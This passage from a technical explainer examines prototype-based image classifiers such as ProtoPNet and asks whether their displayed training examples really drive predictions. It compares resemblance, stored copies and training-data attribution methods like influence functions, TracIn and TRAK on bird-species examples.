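Each species has about 30 training photographs with 49 latent patches in each, so each prototype has roughly 1,500 candidates. Training also uses altered copies of the photographs, but *ProtoPNet*, the code package for the paper by Chen, Li and colleagues, searches only the unaltered ones. The source image is therefore a real photograph of the right species, cropped to the bird. Each prototype has its own search, so two prototypes can match the same latent patch.

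The third stage adjusts only the weights $w_{kj}$. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of each weight between a prototype and a species other than its own, which drives most of these weights close to zero. Chen and colleagues use this penalty to avoid arguments of the form "this is a clay-coloured sparrow because it does not look like a Brewer's sparrow". Because the convolutional layers and prototypes stay fixed, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

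The three stages can repeat, but the final adjustment of the convolutional layers must come before the final projection. Changing those layers afterward would also change the latent patches of the source image, so the stored copy would no longer match its original. The third stage changes neither the patches nor the copy, so the match is exact when training ends there.

Chen and colleagues also describe a way to remove bad prototypes. They find the training patches nearest to each prototype, which usually show one kind of thing, such as heads of black-footed albatrosses or yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. When the nearest patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually represents background, and a program can delete it.

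### Cutting out the patch for display

A prototype is a vector of at least 128 numbers, so a user cannot view it directly. To display it, ProtoPNet runs the source image through the network and computes the prototype's similarity map. The map peaks where the prototype came from, because the distance there is zero. The program enlarges the map from 7 by 7 values to the size of the image, filling in the values between the original points. It then keeps every pixel at or above the enlarged map's 95th percentile and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains them.

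A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 pass the percentile cutoff. If they form a compact square, it is about 50 pixels wide, somewhat larger than the 32-pixel region that one latent patch represents. If they fall into two distant groups, the rectangle also covers everything between them. The percentile fixes how many pixels pass, whatever the size of the pattern the network detected. The enlarged map also may not mark the pixels that produced the score.

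### How much projection can change

Projection moves the prototypes, so a photograph that the network classified correctly beforehand might get a different answer afterwards. Theorem 2.1 in the paper of Chen and colleagues gives conditions under which this cannot happen. For one such photograph, let $b$ be a prototype before projection, $a$ the same prototype after projection, and $z$ the latent patch nearest to $b$. The theorem assumes that for some number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

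1. The same latent patch $z$ is still the nearest one after projection.
2. Each prototype of the correct species starts no further than $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ from $z$ and moves by at most $(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,\|z-b\|$.
3. Each prototype of another species moves by at most $\theta\,\|z-b\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
4. Every species has the same number of prototypes, $m$, with a weight of 1 for their own species and 0 for all others.

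The logit for the correct species can then fall, and the logit for any other species can rise, by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m\,\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

If the top two logits are at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart before projection, the prediction stays the same.

If $\delta = 0.5$ and the distances in the sparrow example, 0.14 and 0.55, were measured before projection, the clay-coloured head prototype may move by up to 0.03 and the Brewer's head prototype by up to 0.09. With ten prototypes per species, $\Delta_{\max}$ is $10\log 2.25$, or 8.1, so the top two logits must be at least 16.2 apart. Other values of $\delta$ reduce this gap only slightly, because $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is always greater than 2 and the required gap is therefore always more than $20\log 2$, or about 13.9. A gap of $20\log 2$ means the network assigns the correct species a probability $2^{20}$, or about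 a million, times that of its nearest rival.

This makes the guarantee weak for difficult pairs of species, where a user would most want one. Projection may still change few predictions, because the bound is loose. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the prototypes can barely move under the theorem's conditions and the logits can hardly change, yet the required gap is still 13.9. The fourth condition also fails during the first round of training, when the weights to other species are −0.5.

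The bound is large mainly because it adds up the worst case for all ten prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (2020), a method that merges similar prototypes after training, uses the same logarithm but counts only the prototypes that are replaced. Replacing one prototype can lower the logit of its species by at most 0.69 to 0.81, depending on $\delta$.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reviews several later designs that leave out projection, including ProtoPFormer and ViT-NET, which are built on vision transformers. Their developers left it out mainly because it lowers accuracy. Without projection, the stored vector still helps determine the logits, but it is no longer a copy of anything. The training patch shown beside it is found by a search after training.

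### Accuracy in 2019 and since

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on top of six convolutional networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. All the networks used photographs cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
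| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of both VGG networks and lowered that of the other four by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined model had 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photographs, three single networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and their combination reached 80.8%. That was well above the 63.0% that Chen and colleagues list for a class activation map network, but below the 82.0% of FCAN, another attention model, the 84.1% of B-CNN, which offers no explanation, and the results of RA-CNN and MA-CNN. On photographs of 196 car models the gap was smaller, with combined ProtoPNets at 91.4%, RA-CNN at 92.5% and MA-CNN at 92.8%.

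These figures may be slightly too high. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the published ProtoPNet code had no separate validation set and let test accuracy influence when training stopped. Many later designs inherited this practice. Using the published code and instructions, the paper's team came close to the original accuracies but could not match them.

In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) improved the original design by replacing squared distance with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. Among the models they selected on validation data, the version built on ResNet-50 improved from 84.5% to 86.5% on the bird photographs, while the number of prototypes fell from 1,682 to 829. The appendix also lists gains from 69.2% to 78.6% with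 DenseNet-161 and from 69.2% to 73.4% with VGG-19. Scaling all vectors to the same length before measuring squared distance brought most of the benefit, except with VGG-19. ResNet-50's lead probably comes partly from its earlier training on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals.

Results for the same design can differ widely between papers. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) reports only 22.4% accuracy for ProtoPNet on the bird photographs, 50.5% for ProtoPFormer and 74.1% for ProtoViT, a newer design for vision transformers. Kim and Ha followed each method's official training procedure but did not reimplement the methods in a common framework. ProtoPNet's accuracy is 22.4% in this 2026 paper and 84.5% in another, a difference due more to the underlying networks and training settings than to prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues, who reviewed 53 papers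 published between 2019 and 2025, describe these models as hard to tune and still less accurate than networks without built-in explanations.

### What counts as a case in later designs

ProtoPNet displays each prototype as a patch of one training photograph and compares the new photograph with a copy of that patch's vector. Many later designs also show a highlighted region beside one or more training images, but they change the computation behind the explanation.

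ProtoTree, from 2021, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point has a prototype, and the network takes one branch if the photograph contains a good match and the other if it does not. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) lists an accuracy of 82.2% on the bird photographs for a ProtoTree with 202 prototypes, of which a single prediction uses about eight. ProtoTree projects its prototypes onto training patches once, at the end of training, so real patches enter the computation. But the prototypes belong to the tree rather than to a species, so a patch from a warbler may help to identify a sparrow. The network can also use the absence of a match, classifying a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow partly because it does not have the striped head of some other bird. The third stage of ProtoPNet's training is meant to remove this form of argument.

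ProtoPool (2022) keeps the weighted sum but lets species draw their prototypes from a common pool. It has 202 prototypes for 200 species and an accuracy of 85.5% in the same comparison. Its prototypes are also copies of training patches. Since several species can use one prototype, a good match supports all of them, and only the combination of matches can distinguish them. If clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrows share a prototype for a streaked back and give it equal weights, a score of 5 raises both logits equally, so the patch doesn't explain why one is higher.

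A single patch can leave a user guessing what the network has matched, for example whether it was the colour of the head or its shape. ProtoConcepts, the method in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), addresses this by showing several patches. Each prototype is a ball with a centre $c$ and a size $r$, and the score stops rising once a latent patch is inside it:

$$s = \min\left(\log\frac{\|z-c\|^2+1}{\|z-c\|^2+\varepsilon},\;\; \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right)$$

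If $r$ is 0.05, the highest score is about 3.04. Latent patches at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.04 both receive it, although ProtoPNet would have scored them 3.93 and 3.26. The method can therefore illustrate the prototype with any training patches inside the ball, since they all receive the same score. This is a firmer basis for choosing examples than ordinary retrieval, which only finds patches with high scores. However, the formula contains only the centre and size of the ball, so deleting one of the displayed patches after training would not change any score.

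In PIP-Net, by Nauta and colleagues, prototypes are channels of the feature map rather than stored vectors used for comparison. At each location, a softmax over the channels turns the latent patch into values that add up to 1, and training encourages one value to be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The network takes each channel's maximum over all locations and multiplies it by weights that are never negative. Built on a ConvNeXt network, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on the bird photographs. It used 495 prototypes in total but only about ten for a typical prediction, four of them for the predicted species. On PartImageNet, a set of more varied photographs, it reached 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

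Nauta and colleagues first train the channels without species labels. They make two altered versions of each photograph, both of which a person would still recognise as the same picture, and penalise the network if corresponding patches activate different channels. Afterwards they illustrate each channel with the ten training patches that activate it most. The network does not use any training patches to classify an image. The researchers retrieve them only as illustrations, a practice Chen and colleagues had criticised in attention models.

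The softmax removes one weakness of retrieval, that patches with equal values in one channel can differ in the others. It turns the latent patches (6, 3) and (6, 9) into (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). A patch can now have a value near 1 in one channel only if its other channels are near 0, so two patches that strongly activate the same channel pass almost the same values to the rest of the network. The retrieved pictures are therefore better evidence of what PIP-Net detects, even though none of them contributed directly to the logit.

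Prototypes can also be averages. Elhadri and colleagues describe a design from 2025 that clusters the latent patches of training photographs and uses the mean of each cluster as a prototype, without learning the vector separately. Many training patches each contribute a small share of the mean. In a cluster of 40 patches, removing one shifts the mean by 1/39 of that patch's distance from it, provided the other patches stay in the cluster. A picture of the patch nearest to the mean shows a typical member of the cluster, but the network compares the new photograph with the mean itself, which may not exactly match any patch.

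The Engram Memory Network of Kim and Ha goes in the opposite direction and uses whole training photographs. It picks 2,000 of them at random and stores an encoding of each image together with an encoding of its label. For a new photograph, the network gives each stored example a weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and refines these weights over 24 rounds. In each round it updates a vector for the label:

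$$z_y \leftarrow \sigma\Big((1-\alpha)\,z_y + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{2000} c_i\, m_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is the encoding of the label of stored photograph $i$, $c_i$ is that photograph's current weight, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps most values between 0 and 1. The label vector starts at zero, and the network predicts the species from its final value. The new photograph affects the prediction only by changing the weights on the stored photographs, so every prediction uses the training examples, and how much each one counts depends on the photograph being classified.

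The user sees the three photographs with the largest weights. One part of the training objective encourages the weights to be about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over three photographs, though the other 1,997 still have some influence. The network classified 68.7% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 74.1% for ProtoViT. The explanation also no longer shows which part of the bird mattered. In one of Kim and Ha's examples, all three stored photographs show the right species clinging upright to a tree trunk, like the bird in the new picture. The user can see that the photographs are alike, but can't tell whether the network matched the plumage, the pose or the trunk.

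## Three ways a training example can drive a decision

ProtoPNet shows a user the head of a training sparrow beside the head in the new photograph. A user who concludes that the training photograph drove the decision could mean that the two heads have similar vectors, that the network used a copy of the training head's vector to score the new head, or that the network would have classified the new photograph differently if it had never trained on the other one. One of these can be true while the others are false, and each test requires changing something different.

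### What to change to test each claim

The resemblance claim is that the case lies close to the input in the network's feature space. An experimenter can test this without changing the trained network or using the logit. They measure the squared distance $\|z-c\|^2$ between the input's latent patch $z$ and the case's latent patch $c$. They then check whether other training patches lie closer, or edit one of the pictures, for example by painting over the stripe on the sparrow's crown, to see whether the distance grows.

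The stored-copy claim is that a vector copied from the training example is used to compute the logit. To test this, the experimenter deletes the vector from the trained network, leaves the rest of the network unchanged and recomputes the logit. In ProtoPNet, deleting prototype $j$ lowers the logit for species $k$ by exactly $w_{kj}s_j$, the weight times the similarity score.

The training claim is that the prediction would differ had the photograph been absent from training. Testing it means removing the photograph and training again. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the photographs, so two runs on the same data give different logits. The effect of removing case $c$ from the training set $D$ is therefore usually a difference between averages over many runs:

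$$\Delta(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(x;\,D\setminus c)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(x;\,D)\big]$$

Here $v(x;\,D)$ is the logit for photograph $x$ after training on $D$. This describes what a training procedure tends to produce. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) argue in *MAGIC* that people often want to know about one specific network instead, and they fix all the random choices so that only the data can change the result.

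### Where the claims come apart

| Training photograph | Resembles the input? | Copy enters the logit? | Prediction depends on having trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a prototype with zero output weight | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Source with a near-duplicate in the training set | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Source whose patch projection could replace | Yes | Yes | Depends on the replacement |
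| Mislabelled, source of no prototype | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| One of five nearest neighbours on fixed features | Yes | Yes | If the vote is close |

Suppose a clay-coloured sparrow head prototype has a similarity score of 3.95 with the new photograph but an output weight of zero. The user would see two matching heads, but deleting the prototype would not change the classifier's output. ProtoPNet penalises only a prototype's weights to other species, so such a prototype would usually count towards the clay-coloured sparrow logit and contribute almost nothing to the Brewer's sparrow logit. Even if all the prototype's weights were zero, its source image might still have affected the decision, because that image helped to train the convolutional layers like any other training photograph.

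The next two rows of the table depend on projection. Suppose that projection moves a prototype from (6, 3) to the nearest latent patch of its species, (6.1, 3.0). The next nearest, from a different photograph, is (6.0, 3.2). If the new photograph has a latent patch at (6.1, 3.1), the squared distance is 0.01 and the similarity score is 4.61, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001 and an output weight of 1. Three ways of removing the case then have very different effects:

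- Deleting the stored vector lowers the logit by 4.61.
- Deleting the source image and repeating only the projection makes (6.0, 3.2) the prototype. The score becomes 3.93, so the logit falls by 0.68.
- If the training set also contains a near-duplicate with the same latent patch, deleting the source image and repeating the projection changes nothing.

Retraining from scratch would also change the convolutional layers and the prototype, so the true effect could be larger than 0.68, or the logit could even rise.

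If influence is defined by removing one training example at a time, two near-duplicates can each appear not to matter, even though they may matter a great deal together. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The method *This Looks Like Those* suits such cases better because it illustrates each prototype with a group of patches. Its training objective draws several patches towards each prototype instead of only the closest.

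*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case in which scores for single examples cannot predict the effect of removing several together. The training data has four groups, and the outcome is 1 if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Groups 1 and 2 could be two sets of photographs of the same sparrow's head, and groups 3 and 4 two sets of its wing. Removing any one group leaves the outcome at 1, as does removing one head group and one wing group, but removing both head groups changes it to 0. All four groups play the same role, so any method that treats them alike gives them equal scores, and adding up those scores predicts the same effect for both pairs. An experimenter has to remove the groups together to see the difference. For this reason, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian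 Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole subsets by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without them. Their method favours subsets of varied examples over several copies of one example.

Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a Brewer's sparrow as a clay-coloured sparrow. During training, the cluster cost pulls a clay-coloured prototype towards this photograph, and the separation cost pushes the photograph's latent patches away from the Brewer's sparrow prototypes. If projection then copies patches only from other photographs, no prototype explanation will display the mislabelled one, even though it may have changed the features behind every sparrow prediction.

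A single training image can have a large effect of this kind. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a network that distinguished dogs from fish and retrained only its top layer, on 1,800 images. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They could reverse 335 of those 591 predictions by making an invisible change to one training image. With ten altered training images per test image, they could reverse all but one of the 591. They designed the alterations to do as much damage as possible, so an ordinary labelling mistake would usually do far less. They also reversed many predictions at once by altering one image. It contained both a dog and a fish, and the network was less certain of its label than of any other image's.

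The three claims nearly coincide for a nearest-neighbour classifier with fixed features. In a three-to-two vote for clay-coloured over Brewer's sparrow, the five nearest photographs resemble the input, and their stored vectors decide the result. Because nothing needs retraining, deleting a photograph from the training set is the same as deleting its stored vector. But if one of the three clay-coloured sparrow photographs is deleted, the sixth-nearest photograph takes its place, and the prediction changes only if that photograph shows a Brewer's sparrow. The features were also learned from other images, and deleting one of those could change all the distances.

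### Estimating the effect of removal

Training a network again for every photograph would be far too slow, so researchers estimate the effect instead, which is the task of training-data attribution. Koh and Liang adapted the influence function from statistics for this purpose. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training photographs. Now multiply the loss of photograph $z$ by slightly more or less than before, adding $\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the average. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero, and a first-order expansion around $\hat\theta$ gives

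$$\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing the photograph corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as a logit or the loss on the new photograph, the change is therefore approximately

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

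The vector $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the photograph's own loss. It tends to be large for photographs that the model fits badly, including mislabelled ones. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse makes the effect larger in directions where moving the parameters barely raises the loss on the other photographs. The remaining factor, $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$, measures how the quantity of interest responds to each parameter.

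A model with one parameter, $\theta$, can illustrate the formula. Suppose a number $x$ describes the stripes on a sparrow's crown, and the model scores each bird as $\theta x$, with a higher score meaning clay-coloured sparrow. The label $y$ is 1 for clay-coloured sparrows and −1 for Brewer's sparrows, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. With the four photographs below, the best $\theta$ is 0.5 and $H$ is 1. The new photograph has $x=1$, so its score is 0.5.

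| Training photograph | $x$ | $y$ | Similarity to new photograph | Estimated change if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clay-coloured | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| B, near-duplicate of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| C, Brewer's | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.167 |
| D, clay-coloured, mislabelled | 1 | −1 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.5 |

The estimates have the right signs and order but are a quarter too small, because one photograph in four is not a tiny change. If a model this simple were trained on thousands of photographs, the error would almost disappear. The table also shows that a training photograph's influence depends on more than its resemblance to the new photograph. Photograph D is exactly as similar to the new photograph as A is, but lowers the new photograph's score. Photograph C is as dissimilar as possible, yet raises the score as much as A does, because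 learning to give Brewer's sparrows low scores also teaches the model to give clay-coloured sparrows high ones.

### Representer points, TracIn and TRAK

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, take a different route and split the logit itself into one term per training photograph. They consider only the last layer, and add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of its squared weights to the average training loss. If training has reached a point where the gradient for this layer is zero, then

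$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, h_i\cdot h(x), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial v_i}$$

where $h_i$ and $h(x)$ are the features that reach the last layer for training photograph $i$ and the new photograph, and $v_i$ is the logit for photograph $i$. A training photograph has a large term if its features are similar to those of the new one and its loss still responds strongly to its logit.

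With $\lambda = 0.125$ in the four-photograph example, the score becomes 0.4. Photographs A, B and C contribute 0.6 each, and D contributes −1.4. These terms add up to the score, but they are not the changes in score that would follow from removing each photograph. Retraining without D gives $\theta = 0.8$, so the score rises by 0.4, not 1.4, because the other photographs' terms shrink when the model no longer has to fit D. Representer points therefore describe how the existing last layer depends on the training photographs. They do not describe a comparison with a stored copy, as in ProtoPNet, or the result of retraining. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes, they use only the final layer's features, whereas influence functions can account for the whole model.

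The negative terms can reveal training images that a user would not find by looking for the most similar pictures of the predicted class. Yeh and colleagues describe an antelope that a network misclassified as a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes together with larger animals and were labeled as the larger animal.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, keeps the training set as it is and follows the training run. Whenever the network takes a training step on a photograph, TracIn credits that photograph with the resulting drop in the loss on the new one. For small steps this is approximately

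$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,x) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t,z)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t,x)$$

where $z_t$ is the photograph used at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. In the example without a penalty, start with $\theta=0$ and a step size of 0.5, and suppose the new bird is a clay-coloured sparrow. A step on A reduces the loss on the new photograph from 0.5 to 0.125, and a following step on B reduces it to 0.031. The measured credits are 0.375 for A and 0.094 for B, although the two are identical. In practice TracIn adds up the products at a few saved stages of training, which gives both photographs the same score. Neither version loses sight of near-duplicates, but neither is an estimate of what removing one would do.

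Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images, then ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer in this test, which may have put influence functions at a disadvantage. Finding mislabelled images is also easier than predicting how removing them would change a single prediction.

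TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, approximates the network by a simpler model whose features are gradients. Let $\phi(z)$ be the gradient of the network's output on photograph $z$, compressed by a random projection, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix of these vectors for all training photographs. The score of training photograph $z_i$ for a new photograph $x$ is

$$\tau_i(x) = \phi(x)^{T}(\Phi^{T}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

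where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of $z_i$. This has the same structure as the influence function, with $\Phi^T\Phi$ in the place of the Hessian and a last factor that gives more weight to badly fitted photographs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use 20,480 numbers per gradient for CIFAR-10 and average over up to 20 networks, each trained on a random half of the data.

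### Scoring the estimates by retraining

The standard check on all these methods is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. An experimenter draws many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, trains a network on each and records its output $v(S_j)$ for the new photograph. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the photographs in the subset:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big(v(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M},\;\Big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big)_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

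Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists have the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The four-photograph example has six subsets of two. The influence scores are 0.125 for A, B and C and −0.375 for D.

| Photographs kept | Score after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
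| B, C | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, D | 0 | −0.25 | 2 |
| B, D | 0 | −0.25 | 2 |
| C, D | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The influence scores have an LDS of 1. Using similarity to the new photograph instead gives an LDS of −0.33, so in this small case similarity would be a worse guide than random guessing to what the prediction depends on. LDS measures only whether the predicted outputs are in the right order, not whether their sizes are right. The influence scores here predict outputs from −0.25 to 0.25, while the true outputs range from 0 to 1.

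### How reliable the estimates are for deep networks

The influence function is derived by assuming that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither assumption usually holds for a deep network. Koh and Liang tested the function on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that classified handwritten digits. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. However, they continued training from the existing parameters each time rather than starting again, which keeps the new network close to the old one and makes the predictions more likely to match.

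Results for larger networks were much weaker until recently. In the MAGIC experiments, Ilyas and Engstrom trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and removed random sets of 1% of the images. The earlier methods, TRAK and an approximate influence function, EK-FAC, had an LDS of about 0.25, while MAGIC reached 0.96. MAGIC computes the influence function exactly by going backwards through the whole training run. It starts from the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters, works out at each earlier step how much the output would have changed if a photograph in that step had counted slightly more, and adds up these amounts over all steps.

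The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which try to predict the average over many retrainings, because Ilyas and Engstrom scored them on one network with its random choices fixed. MAGIC takes a lot of computation for more than a few predictions, since each test image requires three to five times as much as training the network. It also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects, and standard procedures often have to be modified to meet this condition. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the quantity the method carries back through training can grow until it overflows in a full run.

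Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the exact calculation for ten CIFAR-10 networks, with 500 test images each. The average LDS was 0.91 after removing 1% of the training images and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a small language model, where they studied only the fine-tuning data, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The decline on CIFAR-10 is expected because the method uses a linear approximation around the existing training set, which becomes less accurate as more images are removed.

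They also tried to reduce the computation. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many test images, so they chose 50 or 100 combinations and used them to reconstruct the scores for all 500 images. With 100 passes, their best method had an LDS of 0.45 after removing 1% of the images and 0.37 after removing 5%. So as of late 2026, accurate estimates for a deep image network are possible, but they require a pass through training for every prediction to be explained.

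Some of the low scores reported over the years come from randomness in the retrained networks and not from bad attribution. Vary and colleagues trained networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, 40 times each. For the median test image, the variance between runs on the same half was 3.43 times the variance due to which half they used. If $\lambda$ is this ratio and an experimenter averages over $R$ runs per subset, a perfect prediction of the average output would still have a correlation of only

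$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

with the measured outputs. This is 0.48 for a single run and 0.77 for the customary five. Vary and colleagues estimate the variance between runs and correct for it, which needs as few as two runs per subset.

By the same ratio, the training claim is hard to test for one photograph. Suppose all 50,000 training images had effects of equal size, some positive and some negative, that added up. Each effect would be about 200 times smaller than the typical variation between runs. Photographs that closely resemble the input may matter far more than this average, but comparing two or three retrained networks would usually not detect an effect.

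A reasonable LDS also does not guarantee that the scores reflect what a particular network has learned. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that TRAK scores were still informative when computed on untrained networks with random parameters. Such scores can depend only on the images and the network's general design. They may roughly predict how a class of networks behaves on average, but they do little to explain why one trained network preferred the clay-coloured sparrow.

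None of these studies used a part-prototype network, where projection would cause a problem for influence functions. An influence function measures the effect of giving a photograph slightly less weight in the loss, but projection can still select the photograph's latent patches unless it is removed completely. The formula can therefore capture how a source image shaped the features and output weights, but not the effect of losing the stored copy of its patch. Small changes in the features could also make a different patch the nearest to a prototype, and the prototype would then jump to that patch.

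### Similar examples and influential examples

Koh and Liang compared two models on the same photograph of a fish. One was a support vector machine that compares images by their pixels, and the other was the network with the retrained top layer. In the pixel-based model, training images had less influence the further they were from the photograph. Nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly harmed, much as in a nearest-neighbour vote. In the network, both fish and dogs could help or harm, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the fish. Both models classified the photograph correctly, but a display of similar training images would have been a good guide to influence only for the pixel-based model.

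In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of ranking, using image, text and tabular data. For each of 500 test examples, they ranked the training examples by several measures and took the top-ranked one for each measure. In one test, they checked whether this training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the test example. In another, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test example. They repeated each test ten times.

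| Ranking by | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Product of loss gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine similarity of last-layer features | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The influence function did badly because a few training examples with extremely large gradients ranked highest for many test examples, whatever their class. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring the length of the vectors. Relative influence, a method from *RelatIF* (2020), makes a similar correction by comparing a training example's effect on one prediction with its effect on the model as a whole. This correction more than doubles the share of examples from the right class, but the training examples are no longer ranked by how much removing them would change the prediction.

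Hanawa and colleagues present the two class tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, and these numbers are best read that way. Photograph C in the small example, a Brewer's sparrow that raises the score for clay-coloured sparrow, would fail the same-class test even though its influence is real. Their more modest test of faithfulness checks whether the ranking changes when a network with random parameters replaces the trained one. The influence function and both cosine measures in the table passed, while similarity between raw pixels failed because it doesn't use the model. A measure can pass this test without predicting the result of any retraining.

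Hanawa and colleagues exclude networks such as ProtoPNet that have cases built in. ProtoPNet would pass the same-class test almost automatically, since it explains a prediction with prototypes of the predicted species. For the same reason, it cannot show a user the photographs of other species that helped, even though the separation cost lets the Brewer's sparrow photographs directly shape the clay-coloured sparrow prototypes.

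### Retraining without the source images

A part-prototype network displays the training photographs that supplied the prototypes behind a prediction. The obvious way to test whether training on those photographs influenced the prediction is to delete them from the training set, retrain the network, and see whether the prediction changes. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest work changes the prototypes but not the training images. In *But that's not why* (2022), users reject prototypes that do not show the bird, and the network trains again with an added penalty that steers it away from them. Between 38 and 77 prototypes missed the bird after the first round, and almost none did after five rounds. Accuracy was about 74% to 75%. The photographs that supplied the rejected patches apparently stayed in the training set, so the experiment shows that a network can find other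 patches to copy, but not how much it had depended on those photographs. *ProtoExplorer* (2023) and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) also let users remove or replace prototypes in a trained network, which is relevant to the stored-copy claim.

A retraining experiment would need a control. Each species has about 30 training photographs and ten prototypes, so the source images could make up a third of the clay-coloured sparrow photographs. Deleting that many would probably lower the logit whichever ones they were. The control networks would therefore lose the same number of clay-coloured sparrow photographs, none of them source images, and the comparison would need enough runs to average out the randomness. Near-duplicates of the source images would also have to be deleted, or projection could restore almost the same prototypes.

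A faster version would keep the trained convolutional layers, repeat the projection without the source images and readjust the output weights. This takes little more than a search through stored latent patches, so researchers could do it for every prototype in the network. It would show whether many other patches would have worked as well as the displayed one, as in the example where the logit fell by only 0.68, or whether no other photograph of the species has a comparable one. It would not measure how the source images affected the training of the convolutional layers.

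## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it seems reasonable to people. It can be one without the other. For example, a second program could learn from birdwatchers' captions to write a reason for each of a classifier's predictions, such as "clay-coloured sparrow, because of the pale stripe on its crown". Its reasons would be plausible, but nothing would ensure that they matched what the classifier computed. Deleting a stored vector or retraining without a photograph tests faithfulness by checking an explanation against the network's behaviour.

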